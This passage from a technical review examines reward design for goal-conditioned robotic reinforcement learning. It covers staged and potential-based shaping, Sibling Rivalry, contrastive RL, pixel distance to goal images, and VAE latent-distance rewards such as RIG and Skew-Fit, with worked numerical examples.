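Designers can address some of these problems by giving a reward for each stage of a task. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, did this for a simulated arm that had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The fullest version of their reward had these components:

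| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper approaches the first brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Arm moves the held brick towards the second one | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

The distance from the first brick to its place on the second one only counts while the arm is holding the brick, so the arm earns nothing for pushing the brick along the table towards the stack. This fixes the problem in the lifting example. The distance terms are also bounded, so a large error at one stage cannot outweigh the reward for a later stage.

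Popov and colleagues compared four versions of a reward for stacking bricks. With a reward only for stacked bricks, agents did not learn the task. When a reward for grasping was added, they learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the agents still learned nothing beyond grasping. They learned to stack only with the full version, which included smooth distance terms. This is good evidence that distance rewards can help in manipulation if the designer breaks the task into stages. It may also help explain why adding a simple term for moving the gripper towards the object did not make the rewards of Andrychowicz and colleagues work.

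However, each stage adds another rule that can go wrong. Popov and colleagues reported three unexpected failures while designing the reward components. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, the agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. In the third, the agent flipped the brick because of a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

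The flip makes sense given how Popov and colleagues defined a grasp. In their reward table, a brick counts as held if it is at least 3 cm above the tabletop, on the grounds that it could not be there otherwise. But a program has to measure the height at some point on the brick, and turning the brick over can raise a point near its underside without lifting the brick. They did not specify which point they used, so this mechanism is likely but not documented. The flipped brick earned the grasping reward without a grasp, which made it a wrong optimum for that component of the reward.

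The agent that held a brick without stacking it was in a local optimum, since stacked bricks earned more than held ones. The arithmetic is similar to that for the untouched box. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step for holding the brick next to its place on the stack, 1 per step after stacking it, and 0 after dropping it. Ignoring the time the attempt takes, trying to stack increases the expected reward only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. A larger reward for the second-last stage makes that stage easier to learn, but it also raises the success rate needed to make the last stage worth attempting.

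Popov and colleagues also avoided the need for the staged reward by starting episodes at random points along successful attempts by an already trained controller, so that the agent often began close to a finished stack. The simple reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and every run learned the task within a million steps. The method needs a demonstrator or a controller that can already do at least part of the task.

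### Potential-based shaping

A distance bonus can also create a new best policy unrelated to the task. If a designer adds a bonus for each centimetre the box moves closer to the target, with no penalty for moving it away, the agent can earn unlimited reward by pushing the box back and forth. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents a form of shaping that prevents this. *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes the restriction as a way to avoid positive reward loops.

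The designer picks a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds the following term to the original reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the distance $d$ to the target, then $F = d(s) - \gamma\, d(s')$. The agent receives a bonus for bringing the box closer and pays it back for moving the box away. Over an episode, all the intermediate terms cancel:

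$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the box started, which the agent cannot change, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change which policy is best.

This changes the incentives in the worked example. With the sparse reward, no discounting, and a distance term whose potential is not reset at the end (the less favourable case), leaving the box alone returns −50. An attempt returns −50.3 if it leaves the box 50 cm from the target, and −29.8 if it gets the box to the target for the last 20 steps. Trying therefore gives a higher expected return than leaving the box alone if it succeeds more than about 1.5% of the time, compared with 60% under the plain distance reward. If the potential is reset,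 any chance of success is enough.

This guarantee means that shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but an agent may still fail to find one. Until the first success, the sparse part of the reward is −1 at every step, and only the shaping term varies. A critic that has seen only failures may still learn that touching the box tends to lower the reward. A potential based on the box alone also gives no signal before contact, although the designer can add the gripper's distance from the box without losing the guarantee. Because shaping keeps the best policies of the original reward, it doesn't correct for anything that reward leaves out, such as the orientation of the box.

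With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 1$, the reward that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested looks almost the same as this shaping term. But they used it in place of the sparse reward, so the agent had no separate reward for success. Their reward also lacked the discount factor they used in training. Their result is therefore weak evidence about adding a proper potential-based term to the sparse reward.

### Maximising the best reward instead of the sum

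The max-reward agents of Veviurko and colleagues use the standard dense reward but maximise its highest value instead of its sum. They learned FetchPush and FetchSlide, where ordinary TD3 failed.

Ignoring discounting, this objective does not penalise a failed attempt in the worked example, and neither does the sparse reward. The agent's best reward is −0.20 if it leaves the box alone, and still −0.20 if it pushes the box away, because the box was 20 cm from the target before the push. The agent also receives the best reward so far, adjusted for discounting, as an extra input. Veviurko and colleagues point out that such an agent has no incentive to stay in a local optimum, since leaving cannot take away the reward it has already reached.

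They mainly attribute the Fetch results instead to more stable training targets. A standard critic learns a state's value partly from its own estimate for the next state (bootstrapping), so its training target keeps changing. A max-reward critic's target is the current reward whenever that is the best one available, and this target stays fixed. They demonstrated the benefit on a chain of five states, where entering the last state gave a reward of 1 and entering the middle one gave a smaller reward. When they randomly skipped most of the updates for entering the last state, to imitate a goal that the agent seldom reaches, the max-reward version found the best policy in far fewer rounds of training.

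The Fetch experiment does not show which explanation matters more, because changing the objective produces both effects. It also compares max-reward TD3 only with ordinary TD3. DDPG with HER and the sparse reward already did well on both tasks in Plappert and colleagues' benchmark, so the result shows that agents can learn from this dense reward but does not show that it is the better choice.

Discounting can also remove the incentive to move the box. The theory requires rewards that are never negative, so a designer has to add a constant to a distance reward. Suppose the reward becomes $1 - d$, with $d$ in metres, and the discount factor is 0.98. A box 20 cm from the target earns 0.80 immediately, while a box at the target earns 1, which discounting reduces to about 0.78 after 12 steps. In this example, an agent that needs 12 or more steps to deliver the box has no reason to start. A larger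 constant makes the problem worse because it reduces the relative difference between the rewards for different positions. The constant does not affect an ordinary agent in this way in fixed-length episodes, because it adds the same amount to every return.

### Self-balancing rewards

Another repair compensates the agent for failed attempts. *Keeping Your Distance* introduces a method called Sibling Rivalry, in which the agent makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal. Each attempt is scored by where it ends, and the end state of the other attempt serves as an "anti-goal" to stay away from. Writing $\bar g$ for the anti-goal and $\delta$ for the tolerance, the reward is

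$$r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s_T, g) \le \delta \\ \min\left[0,\; -d(s_T, g) + d(s_T, \bar g)\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cap at 0 means that an agent cannot beat a success by ending far away from the other attempt.

In the box example, if both attempts leave the box alone, 20 cm from the target, each scores −0.20. If one attempt leaves it alone and the other pushes it 10 cm directly away from the target, the pushed box ends 30 cm from the target and 10 cm from the other attempt's end state. The push scores −0.30 + 0.10 = −0.20, so pushing the wrong way is no longer penalised. If the push is instead 15 cm sideways, the box ends 25 cm from the target and the score is −0.25 + 0.15 = −0.10, which is better than not touching the box. A 10 cm push towards the target scores 0.

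The method also filters which attempts the agent learns from. It always uses the one that ended farther from the goal, and uses the closer one only if it succeeded or if the two ended within a set distance $\epsilon$ of each other. The closer attempt is restricted because it tends to show where the distance reward is pulling the policy, which early in training is often a local optimum. Once the agent reliably reaches the goal, the reward becomes the ordinary sparse one.

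Two experiments in *Keeping Your Distance* reproduce the avoidance problem without a robot arm. In one, an agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid and switches pixels on or off to match a target picture. When the distance was the number of wrong pixels, agents quickly learned not to switch any and never made progress. The agent can solve this task without ever increasing the distance, but early on it acts almost at random, and most random switches are wrong. If the target had 20 of its 169 pixels on, for example, switching on a random pixel in an empty grid would be a mistake 88% of the time. In the other, agents had to build a given structure in Minecraft, and with a plain distance reward they stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes.

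Sibling Rivalry prevented this in both cases. Agents learned the pixel task and built structures in Minecraft with high accuracy. These results make Andrychowicz and colleagues' explanation more convincing, because the same avoidance appears in tasks without difficult physics and disappears when the reward penalizes failed attempts less heavily. HER also learned the pixel task quickly from the sparse reward, so Sibling Rivalry was not the only method that worked there.

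The method has practical drawbacks. The agent has to complete whole episodes in pairs between updates, and the experimenter must be able to repeat the same goal and, ideally, the same starting state. This is easy in a simulator but tedious with a physical box on a table. The experimenter also has to tune the threshold $\epsilon$, and the range of values that work narrows as straight-line distance becomes a worse guide to the task, for example in mazes with long walls. None of the four test settings involved a robot arm moving objects, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the Fetch tasks.

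### Learning without a distance reward

A more radical option is to train without a designed reward. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one observation of the finished state and had it pursue that goal in every training episode. Their method, single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a critic to predict which states are likely to follow from an action. The critic encodes the current state and action as one vector and a possible future state as another, and scores the pair by their inner product:

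$$C(s, a, s_f) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$$

Training raises this score for a state $s_f$ that came later in the same episode and lowers it for states taken from other examples. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal. Two states that look close together in space get a high score only if one tends to lead to the other in the agent's experience.

Three of the four tasks used a simulated Sawyer arm, which had to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. A random policy never succeeded on any of them in 600,000 episodes. The contrastive agents first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 episodes with the lid, 9,300 with the block and 15,900 with the peg, and every run went on to solve the tasks. Before any success, the agents learned to move the gripper, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up.

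Liu and colleagues compared this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained on a dense reward. SAC rarely reached the goal in any of the tasks. To check their implementation, they plotted SAC's reward, which rose throughout training. Rising reward with so few successes is what one would expect if the agent were stuck in a local optimum, but the reward curve alone is not enough to determine what the agent was doing.

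Only one of the four tasks, a spiral maze, used plain distance to the goal as its dense reward, so the comparison is not a clean test of Euclidean distance. The other three, all arm tasks, used the hand-written dense reward from Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks. SAC with the sparse reward also rarely reached the goal, even with hindsight relabelling, so switching from dense to sparse would not have been enough. Much of the difference seems to come from the critic. When Liu and colleagues replaced the critic's inner product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, the method stopped working well. They do not have a theory of why the original version explores so effectively.

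Removing the distance reward still leaves open how the agent completes the task. In the block task, one trained policy picked the block up and dropped it gently into the other bin, while another pushed it against the wall of its bin and flicked it across. Both counted as successes because the agent only had to get close enough to the goal at some point in the episode.

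## Pixel distance to a goal image

When the goal is an image, the simplest score is the pixel distance between the current image $I$ and the goal image $I_g$:

$$D(I, I_g) = \sum_{p} \lVert I(p) - I_g(p) \rVert^2$$

where $p$ runs over all pixels and $I(p)$ is the colour at pixel $p$. Some researchers take the average instead of the sum, which does not change which images count as closer. An agent in training receives $-D$ as its reward. A planner, which predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and picks the best, uses $D$ as a cost to minimise.

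### Area and contrast

The formula treats all pixels alike, so an object's influence depends on how many pixels it covers and how much its colour differs from the background. An object with an area of $A$ pixels and a contrast of $c$ contributes $2Ac^2$ to the distance if it does not overlap its target position, because $A$ pixels are wrong where the object is and another $A$ are wrong where it should be.

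Suppose an arm covers 600 pixels and a puck covers 20, both with a contrast of 1 against a plain table.

| State | Arm | Puck | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully out of place | 1200 | 40 | 1240 |
| Only the puck in place | 1200 | 0 | 1200 |
| Only the arm in place | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Both in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Matching the arm alone removes 97% of the pixel distance, while delivering the puck, which is the purpose of the task, removes only 3%. For the puck to count as much as the arm, it would need about 5.5 times the arm's contrast. In the Shadow Hand tasks, a designer has to choose how to weight position against rotation. Here, the camera angle and the objects' colours determine the weights, even if nobody considered their effect.

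The background also affects the distance. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, a lighting change that shifts every background pixel by 0.1 adds about 35 units, nearly as much as the misplaced puck. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) describes both problems: very different states may differ by only a few pixels, and the same state can look very different because of an irrelevant background.

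### Where the distance gives no useful signal

A puck of 20 pixels is about five pixels across. Once it is more than five pixels from its target, the two patches no longer overlap, and the puck contributes 40 units whether it is six pixels away or forty. If the image shows a table 64 cm wide, pushing the puck closer earns nothing until the last 5 cm. For a small object, pixel distance therefore works much like the 5 cm threshold in the Fetch tasks, except that the score improves gradually inside the tolerance. (On a patterned table the contribution does vary, but with the pattern behind the puck and not with its distance from the target.)

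Another problem arises when the arm already matches its pose in the goal image. The distance is then 40. To push the puck, the arm must leave that pose, so the distance rises towards 1240 before it can fall to 0. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in navigation, where the permitted route can at first make the view less similar to the goal.

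Whether a planner moves the arm or stays still depends partly on which predicted images it scores. Suppose it considers ten-step plans. If only the last image counts, staying still gives an error of 40, while delivering the puck and returning to the goal pose gives 0, so the planner will choose the push if it fits into ten steps. If all ten images count, staying still gives a total error of 400, but a single image with the arm fully out of its goal pose adds about 1200, so the planner will stay still. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) sums the pixel error over ten predicted images in its RoboSuite tasks. How much this discourages movement in those tasks depends on how much of the image the arm fills.

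### Exact matches and thresholds

An image identical to the goal image usually means success. In the example, the distance is zero only when both the arm and the puck are in place, so a matched arm with a misplaced puck is a local optimum, not the global one.

The main exception is anything the camera cannot see. If the arm hides the puck in the goal image, the agent can get a perfect score with the puck anywhere behind the arm. A single camera also leaves some 3D positions ambiguous, so *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn et al., 2018) used two cameras for tasks such as lifting an object to a given point.

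A distance of zero is usually trustworthy, but rewarding the agent only when the distance is below some threshold does not solve the problem. If the threshold is above 40, the agent is rewarded wherever the puck is on the table, as long as the arm matches the goal image. A threshold below 40 excludes those states, but then the arm must match almost perfectly. If the arm is 60 pixels long and 10 wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel makes two strips of 60 pixels wrong and adds 120 to the distance. Any threshold high enough to reward a delivered puck with the arm one pixel off (120) therefore also rewards an undelivered puck with the arm in the right place (40).

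The threshold does not help because it is applied after the sum has combined the two errors with the wrong weights. The Shadow Hand tests avoid this by giving position and rotation separate tolerances, but that requires separate measurements, which a raw image does not provide.

### Planners that attended to the arm

Ebert and colleagues had a robot handle objects at random and trained a network to predict the video frames that would follow from its actions. To carry out a task, the robot sampled action sequences, scored the predicted frames, took the first action of the best sequence and planned again. They reported that the arm and its shadows dominate pixel error, so a planner using it commonly matches the arm's position and ignores smaller objects. They gave this as their reason for using other cost functions, but did not report a failure rate.

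Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, isolated the effect of the planner's objective. They gave the planner the simulator's true dynamics, which ruled out prediction errors, and compared pixel distance with an objective that ignores the robot's own pixels. A Fetch arm had five actions to move an object to within 1 cm of a target 10 cm away. Over 100 tasks, the planner succeeded 16% of the time with pixel distance and 95% with the other objective.

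The goal images showed the object in place but no robot, so the problem differs somewhat from matching an arm's pose. In the arm-and-puck example, the arm's presence adds 600 units to the distance and the misplaced puck adds 40, so withdrawing the arm removes 94% of the distance. The planner did choose actions that moved the robot out of the scene instead of moving the object.

The same thing happened when Hu and colleagues trained a dynamics model on one arm and used it to control others. With pixel distance, the model succeeded in none of 20 simulated pushes and none of 30 pushes on a physical Franka arm. When the robot's pixels were excluded, it succeeded in 18 of the simulated pushes and 22 of the physical ones.

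However, pixel distance did well when Hu and colleagues tested it on the simulated arm that had supplied the training data. A standard video model with pixel distance succeeded in 86 of 100 pushes, against 92 for their full method. This test used a different arm and allowed ten steps and an error of 5 cm, so moving the object a little over half of the intended 10 cm was enough. They did not test which of these differences mattered, but the result shows that pixel distance can be good enough for a rough push, even with a large robot in view.

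### Making the object count

The cost that Hu and colleagues proposed separates the robot from the rest of the scene. The robot's joint sensors and a calibrated camera are enough to work out which pixels show the arm. The cost is then

$$C = \lambda \lVert \hat r - r_g \rVert + \lVert \hat o_w - o_{w,g} \rVert$$

where $\hat r$ and $r_g$ are the predicted and desired robot states, and $\hat o_w$ and $o_{w,g}$ are the predicted and goal images without the robot. For pushing, they set $\lambda$ to 0. For pick-and-place, they gave the two terms roughly equal weight and supplied three goal images in turn, for picking, lifting and placing. When they used only the robot term, the agent placed its arm and ignored the block, so separating the terms helps only if the object keeps enough weight.

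Masking the arm does not change how the remaining objects compare with each other, and a small object still gives no signal until it overlaps its target. Masking also rewards the agent for covering parts of the scene with its arm. Covering the misplaced puck removes 20 of its 40 units, and covering the empty target as well removes the other 20. Hu and colleagues recognised occlusion as a possible local optimum but did not find it a problem in practice, because their planner searched well enough to find the real solution. A second camera raised success in simulated pick-and-place from 8 to 14 out of 20.

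Ebert and colleagues let the user click on a point on the object and on its destination. The video model predicts a probability distribution $P_t$ over where the clicked point will be at step $t$, and the cost is its expected distance from the destination $d_g$:

$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t \sim P_t} \lVert \hat d_t - d_g \rVert$$

The pixel distance cost measures the distance between two positions in an image, not the difference between two images. The object's size therefore no longer matters, and any movement toward the goal reduces the cost. Like the Fetch goals, though, a single clicked point doesn't specify the object's orientation.

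The robot also has to track the clicked point. On 30 cm pushes, it succeeded 20% of the time when it used the video model for tracking, 45% with a standard tracker, and 66% with a network that matched the current image to the start and goal images. On 15 cm pushes, it succeeded 83% of the time with each method.

Some goals, such as putting a fork to the right of a plate, do not fix an object's exact position. For these, Ebert and colleagues used a classifier from *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018). For object arrangement, the classifier's training images showed the arm in random positions so that it would learn to ignore the arm. It could then learn a new goal from five pictures of success. Xie and colleagues compared the classifier with the pixel distance to the closest of the five pictures and with the distance between autoencoder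 encodings.

| Test | Pixel distance | Autoencoder distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping a simulated rope, median error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Navigating to an object, success rate | 33% | 44% | 77.8% |

A reward based on the rope's true state reached an error of 0.16. Xie and colleagues considered pixel distance reasonably good on the rope task and attributed this to clean images with a fixed background. They did not expect this performance to carry over to real scenes, and on a physical robot both distances did poorly at arranging objects. These comparisons put pixel distance at a disadvantage, because many different images could satisfy the goals and the agent had only five of them to match. In most of the rope tasks where the classifier led to poor results, the agent had successfully maximised the classifier's score, so it was exploiting the classifier's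 mistakes.

### Learning which differences matter

*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele et al., 2018) introduces DISCERN, a method that aims to learn a reward that ignores whatever the agent cannot control. DISCERN trains a network to identify the agent's goal among a few candidates, given the last image of an episode. The agent's reward is the similarity between the encodings of the last image and the goal. Features outside the agent's control do not help the network identify the goal, so they should have little effect on the reward.

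One of their baselines used pixel distance, with a reward at the end of the episode of

$$r = \exp(-D/\sigma)$$

They tuned $\sigma$ separately for each environment. The value of $\sigma$ affects how steeply the reward falls with distance, but not which of two images scores higher. In the arm-and-puck example with $\sigma = 1000$, the reward is 0.29 when both the arm and the puck are out of place, 0.30 when only the puck is in place, and 0.96 when only the arm is. With $\sigma = 100$, the reward is 0.67 when only the arm is in place and almost zero when only the puck is.

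Another baseline replaced DISCERN's training objective with that of an autoencoder. All the agents used hindsight relabelling. Warde-Farley and colleagues counted a goal as reached if every quantity the agent controlled differed from its goal value by no more than 10% of its range.

| Task | Pixel distance | Autoencoder | DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge* (Atari games) | Did not reach goals reliably | Did not reach goals reliably | Reached a large share of goals |
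| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | Matched neither cart nor pole reliably | Matched both when the pole hung down, neither when it pointed up | Matched the cart but not the pole |
| Finger (turning a free-spinning object) | Matched nothing reliably | Matched nothing reliably | Matched the finger's pose |
| Manipulator (an arm with an object) | Reached almost no goals | Reached almost no goals | Reached almost no goals |

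An agent trained only on relabelled goals reached 12% of goals in *Seaquest* and 11.4% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same as a random policy.

In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine among fish. DISCERN learned to match the submarine's position and ignore the fish, which also affect pixel distance. Warde-Farley and colleagues suspected that the baselines failed in the Atari games because their rewards depended too closely on visual similarity. The autoencoder and a third baseline with a learned reward failed there too, so the results do not show a fault specific to pixel distance. They also provide little evidence about moving objects with an arm, because no method worked on the manipulator task. DISCERN's approach risks neglecting parts of the goal that are hard to control, as the agent did with the pole in Cartpole.

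### Pixel distance in later work

Some later benchmarks combine pixel distance with other signals. For its RoboDesk tasks, *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* adds a classifier trained to recognise success, with a weight tuned by planning in the simulator. *iVideoGPT* (2024) tested a video model on this benchmark and attributed a weak result on one task partly to the benchmark's imperfect reward. Since the reward also includes the classifier, this result does not show that the pixel term was at fault.

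By 2026, researchers working on latent world models mostly cited the problem as a reason to avoid pixel distance. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites Ebert and colleagues for the claim that large objects such as the arm dominate pixel distance, and does not measure the effect again. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) gives a separate reason for planning with latents, that planning directly in pixels takes too much computation. A shorter latent vector reduces the computation, but whether it gives the puck more weight depends on how the encoder was trained.

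## Distance in an autoencoder's latent space

Early work on latent distance mostly used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn from unlabelled images and need no information about the task. This makes them easy to apply to a new scene, but their training does not treat the puck as more important than the arm or the table.

### How a VAE encodes an image

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which train together. For each training image $x$:

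1. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every dimension of the latent.
2. The program draws a latent $z$ at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. The decoder tries to redraw the image from $z$.
4. Both networks change slightly to reduce the loss

$$L = \underbrace{-\log p(x \mid z)}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\, \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big)}_{\text{KL term}}$$

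The reconstruction term measures how badly the decoder's picture matches the original. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ is from the prior $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution that is the same for every image. For one dimension it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

This term is zero if the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every image, and on average it grows as the latent carries more information about the image. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that information. After training, the random draw is no longer needed, and the latent-distance reward compares only the means for the current image and the goal image.

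### Why a small object can disappear

The encoder includes a feature in the latent only if doing so reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the weighted KL term.

Suppose a feature, such as the position of the puck, changes the image along a single direction in pixel space. Let $v$ be the average squared pixel error that remains if the decoder knows nothing about the feature and draws an average picture. Let $\rho$ be the share of this error that is left after encoding, so that $\rho = 1$ means the latent ignores the feature. If the reconstruction term is half the squared error, and the encoder scales the latent as cheaply as possible, its means and its random noise together have a variance of 1, of which the noise accounts for $\rho$. The KL formula then averages to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\rho)$, and the feature's contribution to the loss is

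$$L(\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2} v \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} \beta \ln\frac{1}{\rho}$$

The minimum is at $\rho = \beta / v$. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, the encoder drops the feature when $v \le \beta$. Otherwise, the feature's latent mean has variance $1 - \beta/v$, which determines how much the feature affects the squared latent distance.

In the earlier example, the arm covered 600 pixels and the puck 20, so $v$ is about 600 for the arm and 20 for the puck.

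| $\beta$ | Arm's weight in squared latent distance | Puck's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0 |

With a small $\beta$, latent distance weights the arm and the puck almost equally. At $\beta = 5$ the arm counts 1.3 times as much as the puck, compared with 30 times in pixel distance. At $\beta = 20$ the latent code no longer represents the puck, so a state in which the arm matches the goal image gets a perfect score wherever the puck is. Pixel distance did not have this wrong optimum, because a visible puck in the wrong place always left some pixels different from the goal image.

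The real limit for a puck is probably stricter than in this model. A moving puck changes different pixels at each position, so the latent has to encode its location quite precisely before the reconstruction improves at all.

Whether the latent encodes an object depends on the training images as well as the object's size. Suppose the puck stays at its starting position in 95% of the images because a random policy seldom touches it. A decoder that always draws it there gets 40 pixels wrong in the other 5%, so $v$ is only about 2. Even $\beta = 5$ is then enough to remove the puck from the latent.

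If the latent does encode the puck's position, latent distance may also provide a useful signal at long range, where pixel distance is flat. Images of the puck in neighbouring positions overlap, so the encoder tends to give them neighbouring latents, and a chain of such positions can stretch across the table. However, the loss does not require the ends of the chain to be far apart in latent space.

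In one case where this went wrong, Zhao and colleagues placed a small ball at three positions in a U-shaped maze and compared the distance from A to B, which was nearby, with the distance from A to C, which was farther away.

| Distance | A to B | A to C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Pixels | 4.102 | 4.178 | 0.98 |
| VAE latent | 0.180 | 0.0153 | 11.76 |
| Latent trained to predict motion as well | 1.092 | 2.255 | 0.48 |

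The VAE reversed the order, so an agent at A with C as its goal would start with almost the best possible score. This is a direct measurement of a misleading latent distance, but it covers only three images and one trained VAE. It also does not show whether the encoder had largely failed to represent the ball or had encoded the ball's position in a badly arranged latent space.

### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

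Despite this weakness, VAE distance worked well in one of the first serious tests, Nair and colleagues' reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). A random policy first collects images for training the VAE, 10,000 for most tasks and 100 for a simple reaching task. The program then fits a normal distribution to the images' latents. At the start of each practice episode, it draws a latent from this distribution and gives it to the policy as the goal, so nobody has to supply a goal image until the agent is tested.

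The policy receives the latent of the current image and the latent goal. RIG also uses hindsight relabelling, taking half of its substitute goals from the fitted distribution and half from later moments of the same episode. On simulated pushing, this mixture did much better than either source alone. A related test on the Fetch tasks, which used true positions instead of latents, is relevant to the conflicting results for dense rewards under HER. Ordinary HER often failed with the dense reward, but a version that drew some substitute goals uniformly from the goal space did reasonably well.

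The imagined goals come from the same latent space as the reward, so if the encoder leaves out the puck, the agent gets no reward for moving it and its practice goals do not vary in puck position.

In the simulated tasks, a Sawyer arm had to reach a position, push one or two pucks, open a door, or pick up a small ball. RIG outperformed the other image-based methods, even though they had the advantage of practising with real goal images from the same distribution as the test goals. It came close to the oracle, an agent that observed true positions and received a reward based on them. On the hardest tasks, only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions.

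#### Euclidean, probability-weighted and pixel distance

Nair and colleagues changed only the reward and found that plain Euclidean latent distance did significantly better on pushing than a version that weights each dimension by the encoder's certainty. The justification for weighting is that the reward increases with the probability that the encoder assigns to the goal latent given the current image. They suspected that the weighted version failed because very small encoder variances made the rewards extremely large. For example, a latent error of 0.1 contributes 10 to the distance when the standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.2 when it is 0.5.

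The simplified model suggests another reason. The encoder's variance for a feature is $\beta/v$, which is smallest for features that cover many pixels. Dividing by this variance changes a feature's weight in the squared distance from $1 - \beta/v$ to $v/\beta - 1$. With $\beta = 5$, the arm's weight becomes 119 and the puck's becomes 3. The division would therefore restore the dominance of large objects that plain latent distance had mostly removed. Nobody tested this explanation, which is compatible with the other one.

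Latent distance also led to faster learning than pixel distance, although it sometimes only matched the alternatives across the three environments. The pixel reward was at an unusual disadvantage because an imagined goal is a latent with no photograph behind it, so the program had to decode it into a picture before comparing pixels. The agent therefore had to match a blurred reconstruction, and any object missing from the latent would also be missing from the picture. The experiment is good evidence that latent distance suits RIG better, but it does not show how the two distances would compare on real goal images.

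#### Ordinary autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder has no KL term and no random draw. Nair and colleagues adapted an earlier method that used one, with distance in its latent space as the reward. They found that this reward often did not lead to meaningful behaviour, and pointed out that distances in such a space have no probabilistic meaning.

One plausible explanation is that an ordinary autoencoder does not fix the scale of its latent dimensions. The encoder can multiply one dimension by 100 and the decoder can divide it by 100. The reconstruction is unchanged, but that dimension now dominates the distance. A VAE's KL term discourages this. The same term can remove a small object from the latent, but it keeps the remaining features on a comparable scale. The comparison does not prove this explanation, because the autoencoder method also lacked RIG's imagined goals.

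#### Two pucks

Nair and colleagues suggested that RIG beat the oracle with two pucks because the reward based on true positions contained local optima, but they did not investigate why the latent reward would avoid them.

They also tested agents trained with two pucks on scenes with zero, one or two pucks, and found no drop in performance. A policy that takes a list of positions would need some way to handle a missing puck, but an image has the same number of pixels however many objects are in view.

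#### The physical robot

RIG learned to reach goals on a physical Sawyer arm from about an hour of interaction (10,000 samples) and almost matched the oracle. Pushing took about 25,000 samples. Over 15 test runs, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. The baseline, which combined HER with pixel distance, averaged 14.9 cm with a standard deviation of 5.4 cm.

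These hand measurements by Nair and colleagues are strong evidence that the latent distance reflected the puck's position in this scene, because a policy that only matched the arm's pose would probably not produce them. The learning curve is weaker evidence because it tracks only latent distance. The gap between 4.5 and 14.9 cm is not entirely due to the reward, because the baseline policy took raw images as input and RIG's policy took latents.

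In simulated pushing, the evaluation distance included the arm as well as the puck, so an agent could reduce it by aligning the arm without moving the puck. RIG's agents did not necessarily do this, and the example runs show pucks moving towards their goals, but the combined distance does not separate arm alignment from puck movement.

### Practising rare goals

RIG's imagined goals resemble the images it has already seen. If the robot has rarely moved the object, most of its practice goals leave the object in place, and the agent gets little practice at moving it. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, kept RIG's latent-distance reward and changed how often the agent practises each goal. Their method gives an image $x$ the weight

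$$w(x) = q(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where $q(x)$ is the VAE's estimate of how common the image is. With $\alpha = -1$, an image that is ten times rarer than another gets ten times the weight. With $\alpha = -1/2$, it gets about three times the weight. The program uses the reweighted images both as practice goals and to continue training the VAE. In the simplified model, this second use increases $v$ for an object that seldom moves, so the object is more likely to stay in the latent.

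The standard version of RIG may have avoided this problem because of the images used to train its VAE. Nair and colleagues say they collected these images with a random policy, but Pong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RIG, say the VAE was pre-trained on images sampled uniformly across the possible states. Such images would show the puck all over the table. Pong and colleagues gave neither method this pre-training in their comparison.

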